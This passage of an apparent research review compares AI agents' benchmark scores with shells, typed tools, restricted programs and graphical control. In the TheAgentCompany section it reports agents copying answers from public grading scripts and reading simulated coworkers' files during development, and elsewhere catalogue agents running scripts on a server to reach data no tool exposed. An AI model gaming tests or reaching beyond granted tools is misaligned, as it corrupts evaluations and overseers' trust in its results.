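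Thangarajah and colleagues think the deeper cause is planning. In their view, each harness has its own conventions for when to explore, when to start editing and how to recover from a failure, and a model learns these along with the task. They fine-tuned another Qwen model on 576 records of successful Claude Code runs that included a planning stage. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code but only by 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent, from 35.4% to 39.2%. So some of what it learned carried over to the shell, but the gap between the two harnesses grew from 7.4 points to 13.6.

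Larger commercial models show signs of the same fit. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared OpenAI models in a raw-bash harness and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. The benchmark's tasks are harder and cover four programming languages. All the models did better in Codex CLI, by 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.4. Comparing companies' models in a shell can therefore put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it mainly on other tools, even though the shell belongs to none of the companies.

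### Taking tools away from Claude Opus 5

Liu and Han tested this more directly on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. They ran it in Claude Code with different tools switched off, on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those that annotators thought would take a person more than an hour.

| Setting in Claude Code | Tasks solved out of 45 | Median steps | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
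| Unmodified, three runs | 36, 35, 35 | 34, 32, 39 | $1.83, $1.51, $1.60 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 | 31, 28 | $1.42, $1.63 |
| No shell, one run | 34 | 26 | $1.86 |

Removing the tools for editing files and searching the web, or removing the shell, moved the model's score at most one task outside the range of its unmodified runs. In each case the model edited files with the tools it still had. Liu and Han call the first setting "bash only", but their list of removed tools does not include Claude Code's tools for reading and searching files, so this was a milder test than Fan and colleagues'. Liu and Han's comparison using the newer Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to that test. The model solved 37 of the 45 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 in Claude Code.

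The run without a shell is more surprising, because the model had to write each fix without running the program or its tests. It used a median of 10,031 reasoning tokens, about twice as many as in the unmodified runs, which suggests that it reasoned through what the code would do instead of running it. Memory could also have helped, since a model that has seen a fix in training has less need to test it. Either way, these tasks do not strictly require a shell, though a task that asks for a running server or a trained model would.

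With only 45 tasks, equal totals could hide a difference of several points, so the individual tasks are more informative. Liu and Han compared each modified run with the three unmodified runs task by task, making 135 comparisons per modified run. The outcome differed in 4 comparisons for the run without the shell, and in 7 and 16 for the two runs without editing tools. The unmodified runs differed from each other in 6 of 135 comparisons. The 16 is a little high, but the changes went in both directions and that run still solved 36 tasks. For this model on these tasks, any effect of the missing tools was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

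### Does the interface matter less as models improve?

There is a fair amount of evidence that strong models do as well with only a shell. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published scores, covers models from late 2025 and early 2026 in both SWE-agent, which has special commands, and mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2% in SWE-agent and 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.6 points lower in mini-SWE-agent (68.4% against 76.0%), and three other models scored between 2.4 and 4.4 points lower. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the lowest SWE-agent score of the group but did half a point better in mini-SWE-agent. These scores match those that Fan and colleagues report from the Qwen3-Coder-Next technical paper, which is probably the original source.

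A larger comparison came from Ramp, a financial-software company, in November 2026. Ramp ran coding models both in their own companies' harnesses and in a generic one with only bash. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post, reanalysed the results for 13 models and set each model's change in score against its rating on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These are the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least:

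| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Bash only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

More intelligent models tended to lose less with bash, though the result fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). The intelligence index accounted for about 30% of the variation between models. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same rating, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Two of the three models that lost the most are from OpenAI, while both Claude models did about as well or better with bash. Training on particular tools could explain that pattern as easily as intelligence,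 but six models picked from the extremes can't establish it. The comparison also changes the rest of the harness, including prompts and context management, so not all of the difference comes from the tools.

The Ramp data also cast doubt on a steady decline in the advantage of special tools. In the CAIS results, the advantage of Codex CLI shrank from 25% to 4% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which on its own would suggest that OpenAI's models were coming to need special tools less. But two newer OpenAI models each lost nearly 10 points in Ramp's test. The benchmarks differ, and the model sizes may too, but a regulator could not have predicted the later losses from the earlier trend.

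For models at Claude Opus 5.5's level, the best guess is that the two kinds of interface are about equal for repairing code, with a few points either way depending on the tasks. Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 points with a shell, but Liu and Han found a small difference the other way on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The gain is therefore not good evidence that a shell is now the better interface for frontier models.

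Mistral-Medium-3.5 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that general ability alone determines how much a model needs typed tools. With the full tools, it did slightly better on SWE-bench than the largest Nemotron, 68.6% against 65.8%, but with only a shell it was 24 points behind. A more defensible claim is that skill with a shell tends to come with general ability, because developers of strong coding models have good reason to train for it, but that it is a separate skill a model can lack.

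For a threshold, the exceptions matter more than the average. If the threshold were 60% on SWE-bench Verified, Mistral and the largest Nemotron would both cross it with the full tools, but only Nemotron would cross it with bash alone. But Mistral's developer could recover the 23 points it loses with bash alone by adding seven ordinary tools.

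## Typed tools, shells and restricted programs on office work

A strong model repairs code almost as well with only a shell as it does with typed tools too, but its performance on office work can drop much further if it has only typed tools. In September 2026, Mak and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.6% of the tasks in a simulated software company with only bash, but 24.1% with only typed tools. Much of that difference probably comes from actions that the typed tools did not offer, so the lower figure is a poor measure of what the model can do.

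### Five interfaces in two simulated workplaces

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark of 174 tasks set in a simulated software company. The agent works with a chat server, a file store, a code host and a project tracker, and it can message coworkers simulated by GPT-5. One task is to compare CVs in the file store with hiring requirements in the chat. The other benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or working out a valuation in a spreadsheet.

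Mak and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five interfaces. The first three were typed tools alone, bash alone, and the two together. The fourth was bash with a folder that persisted between tasks, so the agent could save and reuse scripts. The fifth was programmatic tool calling, in which Python programs could call only the typed tools. In the table, the pass rate counts only tasks completed in full, and brackets show 95% intervals.

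| Interface | Opus 4.8 pass rate | Tokens and cost per task | GPT-5.5 pass rate | Tokens and cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | |
| Typed tools | 24.1% [17.8, 30.5] | 945k, $1.20 | 25.3% [19.0, 31.6] | 465k, $0.66 |
| Typed tools and bash | 50.0% [42.5, 57.5] | 569k, $0.55 | 47.7% [40.2, 55.2] | 508k, $0.60 |
| Bash | 50.6% [43.1, 58.0] | 264k, $0.37 | 47.7% [40.2, 55.2] | 377k, $0.56 |
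| Bash and saved scripts | 47.7% [40.2, 55.2] | 249k, $0.35 | 45.4% [37.9, 52.9] | 436k, $0.61 |
| Restricted programs | 29.9% [23.0, 36.8] | 406k, $0.64 | 24.1% [17.8, 30.5] | 242k, $0.54 |
| **APEX-Agents** | | | | |
| Typed tools | 24.2% [20.4, 28.1] | 397k, $0.73 | 23.3% [19.6, 27.1] | 328k, $0.52 |
| Typed tools and bash | 29.8% [25.6, 34.0] | 396k, $0.60 | 29.6% [25.6, 33.5] | 257k, $0.42 |
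| Bash | 30.0% [26.0, 34.2] | 215k, $0.48 | 28.3% [24.2, 32.5] | 176k, $0.40 |
| Bash and saved scripts | 28.3% [24.4, 32.5] | 237k, $0.50 | 29.2% [25.2, 33.1] | 228k, $0.44 |
| Restricted programs | 22.3% [18.5, 26.2] | 337k, $0.61 | 20.6% [17.1, 24.4] | 256k, $0.48 |

On TheAgentCompany, the intervals for bash and typed tools are far apart. On APEX-Agents they overlap slightly, but every task ran through both interfaces, so comparing scores task by task is more sensitive than comparing the intervals. With partial-credit scores pooled across the two models, bash beat typed tools by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany (interval 20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 points on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7).

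Adding typed tools to bash changed the pooled score by less than one point on either benchmark, and saved scripts brought no detectable gain. The typed tools therefore did no measurable harm when the agent also had a shell, and the large loss occurred only when it had none. However, Opus 4.8 used about twice as many tokens on TheAgentCompany when it had both typed tools and bash.

### Why the shell did better

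As in code repair, one shell call can do work that takes several typed calls, such as searching a whole folder of CVs for a required skill. The median number of calls on TheAgentCompany was similar, at 14.0 with typed tools and 12.8 with bash, so the shell agents got more done per call. The typed-tool agents made an exact repeat of an earlier call in 16.2% of cases, compared with 0.3% for bash.

Typed tools also take up space in the model's context, through both their descriptions and their results. Many services now publish typed tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. GitHub's official MCP server offers 44 tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that four of the five MCP-capable harnesses they tested sent all 44 descriptions with every request.

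Bundling calls and saving context explain differences in token use better than differences in pass rate. Restricted programs can also bundle calls and discard unwanted results, yet they recovered little of the shell's lead over typed tools. They cut Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany by more than half but raised its pass rate by only 5.8 points. GPT-5.5 used about half the tokens and did no better. The test is imperfect because the models wrote these programs rather badly. Only 65.2% of program calls on TheAgentCompany reported success, compared with 92.1% of shell calls, and a typical program made only two typed calls. Better programs might have closed more of the gap.

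The remaining explanation is that the catalogue lacked some tools the tasks needed. None of its 60 tools runs a program, so a model with only these tools can write code to a file but can't run it. The benchmark's software-engineering tasks had the widest gap between interfaces. Claude Opus 5 repaired familiar code without running it, but a task that requires a program's output is harder to complete that way. The scripts that agents saved for themselves point to smaller omissions. Some read text from scanned PDFs and one made OpenDocument files, and Mak and colleagues found no direct counterpart to either in the catalogue.

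The two models' results also fit this explanation. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, but they passed similar shares of the tasks with typed tools (24.1% and 25.3%), and both roughly doubled their pass rate with bash. If the main problem had been one model's unfamiliarity with typed tools, the gap between typed tools and bash would probably have differed more between the two models.

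During development, agents used the shell to copy answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or to read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported; otherwise, some of the shell's measured advantage would have come from cheating.

### Whose catalogue was it?

Mak and colleagues wrote the typed tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, whereas APEX-Agents came with 20 typed tools. Bash's gain over typed tools was about four times as large on TheAgentCompany. Part of the 24.6-point gap may therefore be due to the quality of their tools, and another team might have written better ones.

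It is hard to know how large that part is, because the benchmarks also test different kinds of work. With all five interfaces, most failures on APEX-Agents came from omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules and wrong numbers. A shell does little to help a model that has misread a contract, and the interface mattered least in corporate law. Running the same 174 tasks with a second tool catalogue would have separated the effect of tool quality from the effect of the kind of work.

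Results with the home-made catalogue may also overstate how well typed tools would work in practice. Mak and colleagues designed it around the benchmark's tasks, whereas a company that compiles tools for its staff has to guess what they will need. Even with that advantage, the catalogue performed much worse than a shell.

### One tool that can send any request

A larger study, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, April 2026), examined what catalogues leave out. It used 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for hosting software projects, and ERPNext for managing business records. Most of the team works at ServiceNow. They used widely used open-source MCP servers unmodified instead of writing their own catalogues, with 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext.

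The study first compared a catalogue agent with an agent that had a terminal and a file system. It then added an agent with one tool, `api_call`, which takes a method, a path, a query and a body, and sends the request to the platform's programming interface (API). This third agent had no shell or files, but it could send any request the platform accepts.

| Interface | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
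|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | | | | | |
| Typed-tool catalogue | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| One general API tool | 72.6% | 80.8% | 68.1% | 73.5% | $0.15 |
| Terminal and files | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | | | | | |
| Typed-tool catalogue | 16.1% | 46.8% | 68.9% | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| One general API tool | 79.5% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 79.2% | $0.25 |
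| Terminal and files | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |

The single tool, `api_call`, closed the gap of about 40 points between the catalogue and the terminal. Its 0.8-point lead over the terminal is about six tasks, well within chance. Since `api_call` is itself a typed tool and the agent using it had no terminal, neither typed calls nor the lack of a terminal can explain much of the catalogue agent's low score. That agent did badly because its tools were too narrow.

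The number of tools did not predict coverage. The catalogue agent did worst on ServiceNow, where it had 83 tools, and best on ERPNext, where it had seven. ERPNext's tools could create, read or update any type of record, while most of ServiceNow's covered a single narrow operation.

In one recorded example, two agents tried to order an iPad through ServiceNow. The catalogue agent found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed. The terminal agent first sent a badly formatted request and tried some wrong addresses, but then wrote the request to a temporary file, found the right address and completed the order. The catalogue agent could not have recovered this way even with a more capable model.

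Bechard and colleagues judged 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks structurally infeasible through the catalogue for reasons of this kind. When they kept only the 444 tasks across the three platforms that seemed feasible through every interface, Sonnet 4.6's gap shrank from 39.8 points to 21.1, as it scored 51.6% through the catalogue and 72.7% through the terminal. Some of these remaining tasks were still infeasible through the catalogue. A tool for creating a support incident might accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the platform supports. If the task needs one of the missing fields, a person limited to the same tool would fail too.

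Agents can also get around the limits of a tool catalogue. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, a catalogue agent created a script and ran it on the platform's own server to obtain data that no tool exposed. Judging by the success rates, catalogue agents passed roughly 9 to 17 of the 210 supposedly infeasible tasks, depending on the model. Counting the listed tools can therefore overstate or understate what an agent can reach.

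The single-tool result is limited because most of the tasks need only a few requests to one platform. On ServiceNow, 97.3% of Sonnet 4.6's terminal calls were web requests sent with the `curl` command, so the shell did little that `api_call` could not do. On larger jobs, a terminal agent can save a long result to a file and search it, or update dozens of records with one loop, while `api_call` needs a separate turn for each record. `api_call` also can't run programs, so it would not replace the shell for much of the software work in TheAgentCompany.

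A narrow catalogue also hides differences between models. Through the catalogues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.1% and the much smaller Qwen-3.6-27B scored 31.9%, a gap of about 5 points. In a terminal, they scored 77.5% and 54.5%, a gap of 23 points. A regulator who saw only the catalogue scores would think the models were about equally capable at this work.

### Restricted programs over the same tools

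Programmatic tool calling leaves reach almost unchanged, because the model can still act only through the listed functions. Any difference from direct calls should therefore come from ease and cost. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 309 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Programmatic calls matched or beat direct calls for 11 of 14 models, with gains of up to 10.6 points.

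The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 20 and 27 points. They tended to write the characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. This is purely a problem of ease, but a tester could easily mistake it for an inability to choose the right tool.

In Patel and colleagues' test, programs helped most when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 could issue up to 70 direct calls in a single step without missing any, but it succeeded only 75% of the time at 72 calls and never at 100. With a program it managed all 100, because it could put the calls in a loop instead of writing each one out. However, the functions only returned their own arguments, so the test measured how well models write calls but not how well they use the results to complete work.

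Anthropic's published results for tasks that use real answers suggest that the benefit depends on how much data a program can filter. On web-research benchmarks, programs improved performance by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. With 75 project-management tools, they cut billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On simulated customer service, where the model makes one or two calls and must then reason about the reply, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Programs would not supply an operation that the catalogue lacks, which fits the small gains Mak and colleagues found.

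### When both interfaces can do the job

If missing operations cause most of the loss, then strong models should score about the same when both interfaces can do the whole job. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested something close to this with Claude Code and Codex CLI. They compared each agent's normal tools with a mostly bash interface and with a single tool for running Python and bash, on 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs. Every version could run code, and unlike the restricted programs in Mak and colleagues' study, that code could do anything a shell can. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. The single tool's effect on cost ranged from a 25% saving to a 14% increase, which was not statistically significant.

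Alier Forment and colleagues compared GitHub's 44 MCP tools with its command-line program, `gh`, on one task that involved finding an issue, making a branch, applying a patch, committing it, opening a pull request and counting files. They tested both interfaces in five harnesses, and each interface failed in 3 of 19 runs. In a separate set of repeated runs, each interface completed 25 of 29. Token use varied too much to favour either interface. In matched pairs, runs with the MCP tools used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as runs with `gh`.

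Those equal failure counts are reassuring, but they don't rule out a moderate difference, and they come from one task on a service with a mature command-line program. The agents in the MCP version kept a shell for local work and lacked only the credentials for `gh`. The study therefore compares two ways of reaching GitHub and doesn't contradict the large loss Mak and colleagues found when they removed the shell altogether.

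For weaker models, how easy an interface is to use can by itself produce a very large gap in scores. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested six models on simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments, giving them the same permitted actions either as typed tools or as text commands. The text commands were not a real shell, since the models could not run their own programs. In the housework tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with typed tools. In the shopping tasks, it did better with typed tools, scoring 64.4% compared with 59.5% with commands. For the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Flash, scores with the two forms never differed by more than four points.

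The size of a gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the tools lacked something or the model used them badly. For office work, the evidence that operations were missing is the contents of the catalogues and the fact that a general API tool removed the gap. Either way, a low score through a catalogue is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, while a high score is much better evidence that the model has it, because it succeeded with fewer ways to act.

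Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would both cross a threshold of 40% of TheAgentCompany's tasks if they had bash, with or without typed tools, but neither would come close with typed tools alone.

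## Graphical computer use compared with commands and APIs

A catalogue of typed tools fails when it lacks an operation that the task needs. Mouse and keyboard control mostly avoids this problem, since people can do almost everything in ordinary software from the screen, but the model has to find each control in a picture and take many small actions. Six comparisons from 2025 and 2026 tested graphical agents against agents that used commands or APIs. In one, a model scored less than half as much with graphical control as it did with file and shell tools. In another, a model scored more than twice as much with graphical control as it did on a command line. Most of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers set up the comparisons.

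### One click at a time

In an Android example from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to delete a video called `backup_funny_zebra.mp4`. On a command line it lists the folder, deletes the file and lists the folder again, which takes three steps. On the touchscreen it has to open the Files app, go through a menu to the right folder, search for the video and confirm the deletion, which takes seven. At each touchscreen step, the harness takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action and a point on the screen, the harness performs the tap, and a new screenshot shows the result.

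The model can misread the screenshot. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck) describes one attempt in which a model correctly described a page of search results, then described an input field and its contents when no such field was on the screen. Small errors are also hard to see. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell look much like two entries in neighbouring cells.

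A model that reads the screen correctly can still click in the wrong place. Visual grounding is the skill of both reading a screen and acting at the right point on it. Aggarwal and Welleck found at least one grounding error in 95% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts. The screen may also change between the screenshot and the click, as it does in some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop jobs from the XLANG Lab.

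Long chains of actions multiply these risks. Suppose each action has a probability e of causing an error that the agent never repairs, and that the errors are independent. The chance of getting through n actions is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, an agent would finish 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. Attempts average roughly 30 steps on the original OSWorld benchmark and 318 on OSWorld 2.0. If e fell to 0.1%, the agent would finish 73% of the 318-step tasks. The formula is only a rough guide, because errors tend to cluster on difficult screens, but it shows why a small improvement in clicking can greatly increase the share of long tasks an agent finishes.

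A harness can make the screen easier to read by describing it in text. Operating systems and browsers keep an accessibility tree, mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. It lists each element in a window by type, name and usually position, so a model can look up a button named "Save" instead of finding it in a picture. But the tree depends on labels supplied by the application's developers, and it contains little information about what a photograph or drawing shows. Another aid, called Set-of-Marks, gives the model a screenshot and a numbered list of the elements on it, and the model picks a number instead of a coordinate. In Programming with Pixels, models still picked wrong elements with this aid.

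Text descriptions also change what a test measures. An agent that works from an accessibility tree may pass without understanding any images, but its testers could still describe it as operating a graphical interface.

### Opposite results in 2025

Programming with Pixels gave ten models the VS Code editor and 300 programming tasks, 20 from each of 15 collections. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 22.9% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. When it also had file-editing and bash tools, it scored 50.7%, slightly more than its 48.8% in mini-SWE-agent.

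Much of the loss came from the mechanics of editing. On tasks that required only a short function, the agents succeeded 25% of the time by sight and 100% of the time with the file tools. The extra tools made almost no difference on a group of tasks that included changing the editor's settings and reorganizing code, where Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% by sight and 38.3% with the tools. Some of the remaining failures occurred because models did not identify the right menu command. On renaming and similar jobs, telling Claude to use the editor's built-in command raised its success rate from 25% to 75%.

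*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite a few months later. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop applications, including the flashcard program Anki and the 3D editor Blender. One agent had graphical control, one had only typed tools from the applications' MCP servers, and one had both.

| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Graphical | Typed tools only | Both |
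|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 201 | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The agent in the "graphical" column could also run bash commands. The 17-point gap is therefore between a screen with a shell and a tool catalogue without one, so it can't show that clicking is better than commands. Yan and colleagues give command-line access as one reason their scores were higher than in earlier graphical tests. They attributed 48% of the failures in the typed-tools version to missing tools, much as Bechard and colleagues later found with business software.

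In the graphical version, only about 7% of failures came from missing a target or not finding it. Another 19% came from the limit of 300 seconds per attempt, which penalizes a slow interface. On the 45 longest tasks, the typed-tools agent did slightly better than the graphical agent, completing 18 compared with 16. An agent with both interfaces completed 23.

### Desktop software with and without a free shell

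OpenComputer, from May 2026, contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Wei and colleagues compared interfaces on the 343 of these tasks, from 14 applications, that they considered suitable for a command line. The command-line agent was Claude Code, which could use bash, Python and CLI-Anything, a set of ready-made command-line "skills" for operating desktop applications.

| Agent | Success rate | Average time per task |
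|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, graphical | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, graphical | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

Sonnet 4.6 passed about 20 more tasks through the graphical interface but took more than four times as long. A five-minute time limit could easily have reversed the result. GPT-5.4 was faster than Sonnet at graphical control, partly because it often combined several mouse and keyboard actions in one step.

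The 5.8-point difference is modest, and the test may have slightly favoured graphical control. Wei and colleagues designed the original tasks so that an agent could complete them through ordinary desktop use. Their harness also tries to save the open document after the agent stops, which can help a graphical agent that did not save its work.

In *GUI vs. CLI* (June 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues adapted OpenComputer's tasks for a more tightly matched comparison. Their benchmark has 440 tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions, starting files and final checks. The researchers rewrote instructions that named menus or buttons, and removed tasks that made sense through only one interface.

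The graphical agent was not allowed to run code or shell commands. The command-line agent could use the shell to find skills and inspect files, but it had to make its changes through the CLI-Anything skills or the application's own commands. It was not allowed to edit the files directly or write a program to do so.

The headline result is 59.1% for the best graphical agent and 48.2% for the best command-line agent. But the first figure belongs to GPT-5.4 and the second to GPT-5.5, which Zhou and colleagues did not test graphically. For the three models they ran both ways, the gap was much larger:

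| Model | Graphical | Command-line skills | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | −34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | −31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | −23.9 |

These command-line agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, so the harness changed along with the interface. Even so, the skills were clearly a large part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues judged that the skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks in the tests. In a sample of 80 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, they attributed 93.8% of the failures to skills that were missing or did not work as documented.

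After GPT-5.5 repaired the skills so that they covered every check, its score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is an upper bound for the method, because the repairs used information from the tests that nobody would have in advance in practice. The result still shows that many of the failures had little to do with GPT-5.5's ability to work through commands.

But missing skills can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 passed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same original skills, so GPT-5.4 must have failed many tasks that the skills made possible. Repairing the skills also left GPT-5.5's score on the web tasks at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 using the screen.

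Each interface makes different tasks easy. Every command-line agent built a four-page diagram in draw.io, because a skill could create pages, shapes and connectors directly. Every graphical agent failed, and in the attempts that Zhou and colleagues describe, the agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The results were reversed when the task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. Applications also fill in details such as default names when a person uses the menus, but a command-line agent has to supply these itself and sometimes guesses wrong.

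Missing instructions did not cause most of the graphical agents' failures. On 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which menus to open and which buttons to press. It finished about 20% faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

### A phone without its screen

Gu and colleagues tested whether coding agents could operate a phone entirely through the Android Debug Bridge, a command-line tool for developers. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 71.8%, and the best graphical model they ran themselves scored 69.3%. On the longer tasks of MobileWorld, the scores were 51.9% and 43.2%.

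They also wrote 45 new kinds of task that touchscreens handle badly, such as deleting every file of one type, listing expenses above the average, and finding out which apps are allowed to see the phone's location. The command-line agents completed between 60.7% and 68.9% of these tasks, and the graphical agents between 22.2% and 33.3%. The command-line agents took an average of 10.7 steps per attempt, compared with 18.6 for the graphical agents.

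This suite is good evidence that some useful phone tasks suit commands much better, but it can't show how common such tasks are, because Gu and colleagues selected them for that reason. A bigger problem for the comparison is that no model was used on both sides. The graphical agents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, while most of the command-line agents used leading commercial ones. On MobileWorld, the command-line agent with the weaker MiniMax M2.7 scored only 16.8%, far below the best graphical agent. Some of the command line's lead therefore probably comes from the difference in models.

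### A near tie in November 2026

The most recent comparison keeps the model and the available operations the same. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built programs that let a model move through a 3D building or mark an object in a video. They ran models from Google's Gemini Flash series with two versions of each program, one with on-screen buttons and one with a text API.

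| Task | Text API | Graphical | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Mark part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Mark moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

Each row uses a different scoring method on a scale from 0 to 100, so scores can be compared only within a row. Neither interface was consistently better. Both versions offered the same operations, so missing tools could not produce a gap like the one in MCPWorld.

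Aggarwal and Welleck argue that models no longer need aids such as Set-of-Marks, because developers have trained them to write click coordinates as ordinary text. Their results fit that view, but the programs they tested were unusually convenient for an agent. They designed the controls for these tasks and let the agent send up to 16 mouse and keyboard actions at once. A spreadsheet or an old company portal has many more controls, and its designers did not have an agent in mind. The alternative to graphical control was an API without a shell, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that could write its own programs would have done better.

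### Why the studies disagree

| Comparison | What the command or API side could use | Could the graphical agent run commands? | Graphical lead with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck, code editor | Bash and file editing, with the screen | Only by sight, inside the editor | −27.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | Existing typed tools, no shell | Yes, with a bash tool | +17.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | Bash, Python and skills | Only by sight, in a terminal window | +5.8 |
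| Zhou and colleagues | Skills and application commands | No | +23.9 to +34.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | Android's command line | No | No model in common |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, November 2026 | An API with the same operations | No | −4.0 to +1.4 |

Graphical agents had their largest leads when the other agent was limited to operations chosen for it in advance. On OpenComputer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.8 points lower with an unrestricted shell than with graphical control. On Zhou and colleagues' version of the tasks, where it was limited to skills and application commands, the gap was 23.9 points. This restriction removed much of what makes a shell useful, but it may not explain all of the change because the two sets of tasks are not identical.

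The choice of tasks can favor either interface. Programming tasks mostly consist of editing text and running programs, which is close to the best case for a shell. OpenComputer's tasks began as desktop work, and Gu and colleagues' suite began as a list of things that touchscreens do badly. Each result is reasonable for its own kind of work, but averaging them would not show that either interface is better in general.

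The model's generation matters too, though its effect is harder to measure. Of the tests here, only Aggarwal and Welleck's code-editor tests compare several generations on the same tasks. The gap between working by sight and having the extra tools fell from 35.0 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 31.7 for Sonnet 3.7 and 27.8 for Sonnet 4, over seven months. The near tie in November 2026 suggests that the gap kept shrinking, but it comes from different tasks and another company's models. Rerunning the code-editor tests with current models would give much better evidence.

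### How much of OSWorld needs the screen?

OSWorld is the best-known test of graphical computer use. It gives a model a real Linux desktop and tasks such as duplicating two slides or exporting a spreadsheet. In 2024 the best agents completed about 12% of the tasks, and people completed about 72%. Scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version from July 2025, have since passed the human figure. Wei and colleagues list GPT-5.4 at 75.0%, and OSWorld 2.0 reports 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

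A model can score highly without doing all of this by clicking. Epoch AI, a research group, inspected all 361 tasks in common use and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. In one task, for example, the agent must fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. It has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest.

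OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so agents can complete tasks through graphical control or commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. Epoch AI also found that agents with such a tool scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents with only graphical control.

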